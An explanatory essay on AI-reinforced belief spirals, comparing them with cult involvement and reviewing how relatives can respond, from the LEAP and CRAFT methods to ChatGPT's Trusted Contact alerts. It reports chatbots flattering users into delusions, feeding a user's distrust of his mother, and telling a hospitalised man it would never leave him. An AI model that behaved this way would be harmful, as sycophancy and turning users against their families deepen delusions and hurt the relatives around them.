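The case that did most to end forced deprogramming in the United States began in 1991, when the mother of Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington State, hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross. Ross's helpers abducted Scott and held him for five days. Scott sued, and in 1995 a jury awarded him nearly $5 million in damages. About $1 million of this was against the Cult Awareness Network, a support organisation for families. One of its volunteers had referred Scott's mother to Ross. The network went bankrupt, so other worried families lost a source of help. In Japan, relatives of Toru Goto, a member of the Unification Church,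 confined him for more than 12 years, until 2008.

Some of these parents were right that a group was harming their child, but they wrongly treated their own alarm as proof that their adult child could no longer make decisions. Using force also confirmed what some groups had told members about their families, and it could destroy any remaining trust. Hassan says deprogrammers hired by his family freed him from the Unification Church in 1976, but he later rejected coercion and developed voluntary methods.

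Relatives of chatbot users can seek involuntary treatment. Unlike deprogramming, it requires doctors to find a mental illness and usually a risk of harm, and the patient can challenge the decision. Many people in a belief spiral would not meet those criteria. A man who wrongly believes he has overturned physics has a right to that belief, even if it frightens his parents.

### What a chatbot shares with a high-control group

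Recruiters in some groups shower newcomers with praise and affection, which critics call "love-bombing". A sycophantic chatbot does something similar. Groups typically become more demanding once someone has joined, but a chatbot can keep praising a user indefinitely. A spouse who has to bring up problems such as unpaid bills may seem cold by comparison.

Cults and AI-reinforced belief spirals can both give a person a mission. A cult member may believe they are saving souls, and Tanner believed he had to awaken others. A mission makes ordinary obligations look unimportant, so a relative who asks for help at bedtime seems to be getting in the way of something that matters more.

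Cults and chatbots can also turn a person against outsiders. Almendros and colleagues describe groups that teach members to see their families as a danger to their salvation. They also describe a man whose group persuaded him that his wife had cheated on him in a past life. Soelberg's chatbot similarly treated his mother's anger about the printer as a reason to distrust her.

Constant contact is a weaker similarity between cults and chatbots. A strict group fills its members' days with meetings and chores and may watch them for signs of doubt. A chatbot is available all night, but the user has to open it, and nobody comes looking for him if he doesn't. His relatives therefore have a better chance of spending time with him than a group member's relatives do, if he still wants to talk to them.

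### Where the comparison breaks down

A cult leader who profits from obedience has a reason to demand savings, unpaid work and a break with the family. A chatbot company earns money from subscriptions and may benefit from heavy use, but it gains little if a user breaks with his family. Relatives therefore tend to lose money differently. A cult member may sign over a house to the group, and the family can try to recover it in court. A chatbot user is more likely to lose a salary or spend the household's savings on a supposed discovery, which leaves no group holding money that the family could try to recover.

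The lack of a leader also affects how a spiral ends. Some members leave a group after learning that its leader is a hypocrite, but a chatbot has no private life to expose. However, some of its errors are easy to check. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who believed he had made a major mathematical discovery with ChatGPT, began to recover after he described it to Google's Gemini and got the reply that it was almost certainly false. Another chatbot's opinion may persuade some users who have stopped listening to their families.

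Many users also have no group around them, though some join forums such as the spiralist ones. Without a group, it is easier to leave. A cult member who leaves may lose every friend he has, but someone who stops using a chatbot can still have his old friends if he hasn't driven them away. The cult members in the survey by Almendros and colleagues had stayed for an average of 20 years. Symptoms in the Human Line reports lasted a median of four months, although chatbots have not been in wide use long enough for a spiral to last 20 years.

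A chatbot user has no group to move to, so he usually stays at home. In the same survey, 42.6% of relatives had no face-to-face contact with the cult member, so much of their pain came from absence. A chatbot user's wife is more likely to suffer from living with him, through sleepless nights, long arguments and sometimes fear. People who live with a QAnon believer report more harm, which suggests that living together can be worse for her mental health than distance. But she can also see him get worse, and can call a doctor sooner than the parents of someone in a distant commune could.

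One person can control another without a group. About 8% of the relatives in the survey were worried about someone in a controlling relationship with a partner. But a controlling partner has their own aims and can threaten or follow the victim, so comparing a chatbot to one also overstates what the chatbot does.

A chatbot adapts to each user far more closely than a group can. According to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, people tend to join religious groups whose teachings already suit them. Vegetarians, for example, tend to be drawn to groups that teach the sanctity of animal life. A chatbot doesn't need this match, because it can help one user build a theory of physics and another build a religion. It can also include the user's own mother in those beliefs, while a group's teachings mostly refer to unbelievers in general.

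Many of the partners whom Kamitz and colleagues interviewed coped by becoming experts on conspiracy theories, and relatives of cult members can read a group's teachings or talk to people who have left. There are no such sources for a belief that one man and a chatbot invented in the past month. His wife may be able to learn about it only from him or from his chat logs, which he may not want her to see. But no one has prepared answers to her objections, as a long-established group would have.

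Finally, a company can change a chatbot overnight. According to St-Amant and colleagues, QAnon stayed popular during the almost two years when "Q" posted nothing, because followers could supply one another with new material. A user who depends on one chatbot has no other source of new material, which may be why spiralism declined after OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

An update could therefore end a spiral that months of arguing had not, but relatives can't choose when it happens or prepare for how the user will react. He may grieve for the old version, blame the company or look for another chatbot that agrees with him. The change may not last, either. OpenAI soon reversed its first retirement of GPT-4o, so a family could have seen the user get better and then worse again without learning why.

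## What helps relatives, and what companies offer them

Etienne Brisson's uncle, an accountant in his fifties, created a chatbot companion called AlisS and believed it could love him. He cut off most of his family, and Brisson's mother eventually called the police, who took him to a psychiatric hospital. He kept talking to AlisS there. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* quotes one of its messages from that time: "I haven't left you. And I will never leave you."

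Brisson, then 25, ran a house-painting business in Quebec. He looked for help for families, found very little, and began messaging people on Reddit who described similar experiences. He told the US public radio network NPR that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week, and that about ten replied, reporting six deaths or hospital admissions between them.

### The Human Line Project

The support group that Brisson helped found in 2025 started as a chat among four people. It had nearly 200 members by late that year and about 400 by mid-2026. Members can write to one another at any hour on Discord, a chat platform, and the group holds four video meetings a week. Only about 20 people attend these meetings in a typical week, so most members seem to take part by reading and writing messages.

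At first almost anyone could join the group, and some people who were still in a spiral posted long AI-written messages or argued that their chatbot was alive. Harrison Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before admitting them. They have also given relatives a separate channel, because people who have just come out of a spiral often want to discuss their beliefs in detail, sometimes with reverence for the chatbot. This can be painful for someone whose husband still holds similar beliefs.

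Relatives mainly get the company of people who already understand the problem. One retired woman spent several nights at the top of the stairs while her son screamed and threw things in the basement. He was using methamphetamine, and ChatGPT was reinforcing his paranoia. Dex, the moderator whose own marriage had ended, texted with her on one of those nights. Another member, Marie, whose mother has grown close to a chatbot, said she no longer has to wonder whether her friends and husband are tired of hearing about it.

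The group also tries to get users out of spirals, and moderators say it has succeeded several times. Brisson and Allan Brooks, the Canadian who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, report the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Chad Nicholls, for example, contacted Brooks after seeing him on television and noticing how similar their chatbots' claims were. Brooks says he gets just as many emails from users who insist that he was right all along.

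The evidence for these successes is testimony from the group's own moderators and members. Anyone who agrees to a video call with strangers about a possible delusion may already be recovering, so the group can't tell how many would have got better without it. Its future is also uncertain because Brisson pays for it himself, and in mid-2026 he thought he could do so for another year and a half. Before asking the organisation for advice, families may want to know that it works with lawyers suing AI companies and that its first employee, Brooks, is one of the plaintiffs.

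### What professional bodies advise

In March 2026, 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* noted that there was no handbook for talking to a friend or relative in this state. Professional bodies had written mostly for users and clinicians. The American Psychological Association (2025) lists caregivers among those who must act to keep users safe. Its June 2026 guide, as summarised in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), advises patients to verify what a chatbot tells them and to limit their use so that it doesn't displace sleep, work or time with other people. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* outlines a first response for clinicians, which is to make the person safe, assess them and pause their use of AI.

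The University of Michigan's advice is more useful to a worried relative. In *AI and psychosis*, Stephan Taylor, who chairs its psychiatry department, advises relatives to watch for someone who withdraws from other people or falls behind with work, school or chores. He says it is critical to get professional help if the person seems to have lost touch with reality, because people who start specialised psychosis care sooner tend to do better. In the United States, relatives can call or text the 988 crisis line themselves. Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* also recommends that relatives ask questions and listen without judging, because someone developing psychosis may already feel that their family is against them.

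Advice differs on whether relatives should ask the user to stop. Girgis, the Columbia psychiatrist, told the National Academy of Medicine that asking the person to spend less time on the chatbot "should be adequate". Micky Small, a former user who moderates the Human Line group, offers relatives a free email course, *Supporting Someone in an AI Spiral*, which teaches that telling someone to "just stop" backfires. Neither offers data, but both could be right, because Girgis is describing what to do before a belief becomes fixed, and many relatives learn of the problem only after that.

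### LEAP: listen, empathise, agree, partner

Supporters in the Human Line group use a method called LEAP. The psychologist Xavier Amador developed it for talking to people with a mental illness who don't believe they are ill. Suppose that a husband announces at midnight that he has solved quantum gravity and that his wife doesn't care. The conversation might go like this:

1. **Listen.** She repeats what she has heard and doesn't correct it. "You think you've found something huge, and you feel I'm not interested. Is that right?"
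2. **Empathise.** She responds to the feeling and leaves the theory alone. "That sounds lonely. I'd be hurt too."
3. **Agree.** She looks for facts and aims they share, such as that he has slept four hours and they both want to keep the flat. If he asks whether she believes him, she can say that she is sorry to disappoint him and may be wrong, but she doesn't think the theory works, and she hopes they can disagree about it.
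4. **Partner.** She suggests a joint step towards something he already wants. "You need a clear head for this. Will you come with me to see the doctor about your sleep?"

Her approach can resemble the chatbot's in that she is warm and puts off disagreeing, but she never tells him that the theory is right, and she ends by asking him to do something. A tired relative could still start agreeing at the third step, and he might then quote her as someone he has convinced.

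*Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness* (Tsisar, Zentner and colleagues, 2026) tested a course that included LEAP. Fourteen carers of young adults who had recently been in a psychiatric ward in Edmonton, Canada, took nine weekly video classes, and 13 stayed in the study for two years. None of the 13 was caring for a spouse. Their burden scores did not change significantly over the two years. Scores had dropped after six months when single time points were compared, but the study had no control group, and families recruited soon after a hospital stay might well have felt better by then anyway. The course also taught other skills, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that LEAP works.

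### CRAFT: getting a reluctant person into treatment

Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) trains the relatives of people who drink or take drugs and refuse treatment. The relative first checks whether a change in her behaviour could provoke violence, and makes a safety plan. She then works out what usually comes before the drinking and what the drinker gets from it. She learns to make short, specific requests, to reward sober time, and to stop protecting him from the ordinary consequences of drinking. Finally, she picks a moment when he is worried about himself and offers him an appointment she has already arranged. Throughout, she works on improving her own life, whether or not he changes.

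Applied to chatbot use, this might mean a wife notices that her husband opens the chatbot when the children are in bed and he feels unappreciated. She could plan something he enjoys for that hour, and stop making excuses to his manager when he misses a morning's work.

In a 1999 trial, Miller, Meyers and Tonigan randomly assigned 130 relatives and friends of drinkers to one of three programmes. The drinker entered treatment in 64% of cases with CRAFT, 30% when the family prepared for a surprise confrontation, and 13% when a counsellor encouraged the relative to join Al-Anon, a fellowship for families of drinkers. But the relatives' own wellbeing improved about equally in all three groups, so a programme can help relatives without getting the drinker into treatment. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may simply have come with time.

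CRAFT would need changes for a belief spiral. Relatives of a drinker know what kind of treatment to look for, but there is no established treatment for someone who has a false belief about, say, physics and no diagnosis. Letting the person face the consequences of their behavior is also riskier if they are psychotic, because they may lose their job without connecting the loss to the chatbot, and their family may depend on that income.

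### Exit counselling

Exit counselling is the voluntary successor to deprogramming. A counsellor first spends time with the family, learning about the group and how the relatives talk to the member. The family then invites the member to a meeting, which he is free to leave. The counsellor, often with a former member, explains how the group recruits and keeps people, and lets the member draw his own conclusions. Exit counselling appears never to have been tested in a randomised trial, so the evidence for it comes from counsellors and the people they have helped.

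Help from former members may suit belief spirals better than one would expect. Each user's belief is different, but chatbots flatter users in much the same way, so a former user can help in the way a former member does. A moderator called James was still trying to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, and had spent $900 on a computer to do it, when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. He recognised his own story without anyone having argued with him about his own chatbot.

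A relative who wants to discuss the belief itself has a harder job. A man whom 404 Media calls David offered to look at a friend's computer code and received thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations, which mixed spirituality and quantum physics with code that didn't run. He and his friend eventually discussed how one would know if ChatGPT were lying. Discussing that question requires no knowledge of physics and is probably more productive than rebutting the conversations page by page.

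### Family therapy and courses for carers

Family therapy for psychosis has by far the strongest evidence. A therapist meets the relatives, usually with the patient, for ten or more sessions over several months. The family learns about the illness and practises making requests without criticism. They work on one household problem at a time, listing possible solutions, trying one and reviewing how it went. They also agree on what everyone will do if early signs of relapse appear.

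A 2010 Cochrane review by Pharoah and colleagues combined 32 trials with 2,981 participants, mostly people with schizophrenia, and found that family intervention cut the risk of relapse by about 45%. It prevented roughly one relapse for every seven families treated, though the reviewers thought weaknesses in the trials might have inflated the effect. The patients were already in care, so the result is of little use to relatives of someone who won't see a doctor.

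Other programmes teach the relatives alone. The US charity NAMI runs a free course called Family-to-Family, taught by people who have a relative with a mental illness. Dixon and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 318 relatives to take it at once or wait at least three months. Those who took it at once gained more knowledge and confidence in coping and reported less distress. NAMI California's *Helping Support Someone with a Mental Illness* (2025) also lists free support groups for any adult whose loved one has symptoms of a mental health condition, so a relative can go before there is a diagnosis.

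Psychosis REACH, another programme for relatives, teaches them skills drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy. Tsisar and colleagues summarise an earlier evaluation in which carers' stress fell and family functioning improved over four months. Distance and cost keep many families from attending in person, so Kopelovich, Blank and colleagues have since studied a partly online version in *Evaluation of a hybrid asynchronous-synchronous delivery model for family intervention in psychosis* (2026).

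All of these trials involved addiction or psychosis, and none tested a method on belief spirals. The results are most likely to apply to families in which the user is psychotic. For other families, the reason to try LEAP or a carers' course is that either one costs little and is unlikely to do harm.

### What companies offer people who are not users

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began to offer an alert that can reach a relative. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact gets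 a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes no part of the conversation.

As launched, the feature covers only self-harm. A man who tells ChatGPT that his mother is spying on him would not trigger an alert unless he also talked about hurting himself, and even then his mother would get the alert only if he had chosen her to receive it. OpenAI cites evidence that social connection protects people from suicide, but it gives no results for the alerts. It also doesn't discuss what it is like to receive one and feel responsible for what happens next.

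OpenAI handles threats to other people differently. In August 2025 it announced that staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm someone, and that they may tell the police if the threat is serious and imminent. The company also takes reports from outsiders, including one from Jane Doe, who alleges that nothing came of it. In the US, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider give a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury, but it doesn't require this, and the exception doesn't cover disclosure to relatives. Whether the Act applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled. If it does, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI would generally need the user's consent before showing those conversations to a spouse.

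Parents of minors can get more information. OpenAI alerts parents to signs of acute distress in their teenager if their accounts are linked. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that told parents how long their teenager had spent on the app and with which characters, but not the content of their conversations.

When a user dies, relatives may want the chat logs to understand what happened, as Suzanne Adams's estate wants Soelberg's. Google has long let account holders choose people to receive their data if the account becomes inactive, and it considers requests from the families of users who have died. Under a model law that most US states have adopted, an executor can normally get the contents of a dead person's private messages only if that person had consented, but can get most other digital files unless the person had objected. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot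 conversation counts as a private message or as another kind of file. Users can avoid the problem by stating their wishes in their wills.

If the user is alive but ill, the simplest way to get the chat logs is to ask for them. The British man whose partner took him to hospital later gave his doctors his transcript.

### Should a company alert the family?

The case for alerts is that someone in a delusion may not see that he needs help, and the people who could help may not know how serious the delusion has become. James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he was involved, while the company had the whole conversation on its servers. In a persecutory spiral, relatives may also be in danger, which gives them their own claim to a warning.

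The case against alerting relatives is strongest when the relative is causing the harm. A woman may use a chatbot to work out whether her husband is abusing her, because it is the one source of advice he doesn't know about. A message telling him that she seems unwell would reveal that she had been talking to it, and he could use the message against her in a custody case. Some users would respond to automatic alerts by hiding their worst thoughts or moving to a chatbot that sends none, and then neither the company nor the family would see the danger. Alerts would also be wrong fairly often, since even trained reviewers have trouble telling a delusion from fiction or an unusual religious belief.

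Letting users choose their own contact avoids most of this, though a controlling husband could insist that his wife choose him. The greater weakness is that a man who already thinks his mother is an enemy won't nominate her, and can remove her if he nominated her earlier. The feature would therefore work best for someone who sets it up while well, such as a person recovering from a first episode. OpenAI could let that person add warning signs other than self-harm, such as several nights of continuous use. Some psychiatric patients make a similar plan, writing down in advance how they want to be treated if they relapse.

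Companies could make more use of reports from relatives. If a user's wife reports a concern, the company can review the account and make the chatbot more cautious without telling her what it found. It would have to check the conversations before acting, because an abusive former partner could file a false report to cut someone off from a source of help. But when there is a threat of violence, warning the potential victim, usually through the police, should take priority over the user's privacy.

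### Do less agreeable chatbots help the people around the user?

Nobody has shown that what companies offer helps relatives. Companies and researchers have instead measured chatbots' replies. OpenAI, for example, has reported a fall in sycophantic replies. A 2026 study in JAMA Psychiatry found that ChatGPT often responds inappropriately to messages that suggest psychosis, according to Psychiatric News (2026). Newer versions did somewhat better than older ones, but the risk remained "clinically concerning", according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*.

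Better replies could plausibly help some families, since a chatbot that questions a user's theory in the first week may prevent months of work on it. Better replies may do less once a spiral is established. Brooks says some people around the support group no longer need ChatGPT because they "see their delusion in everything", and others can switch to a more agreeable product. The experiments on personal conflicts also provide little evidence about the effect on families, because the researchers questioned only the users.

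A company could test whether a less agreeable chatbot helps families by recruiting users who volunteer with a partner or relative and giving a random half of those users the less agreeable version. After three months, it would ask these partners and relatives, who wouldn't know which version the user had, about arguments, sleep, money and fear.
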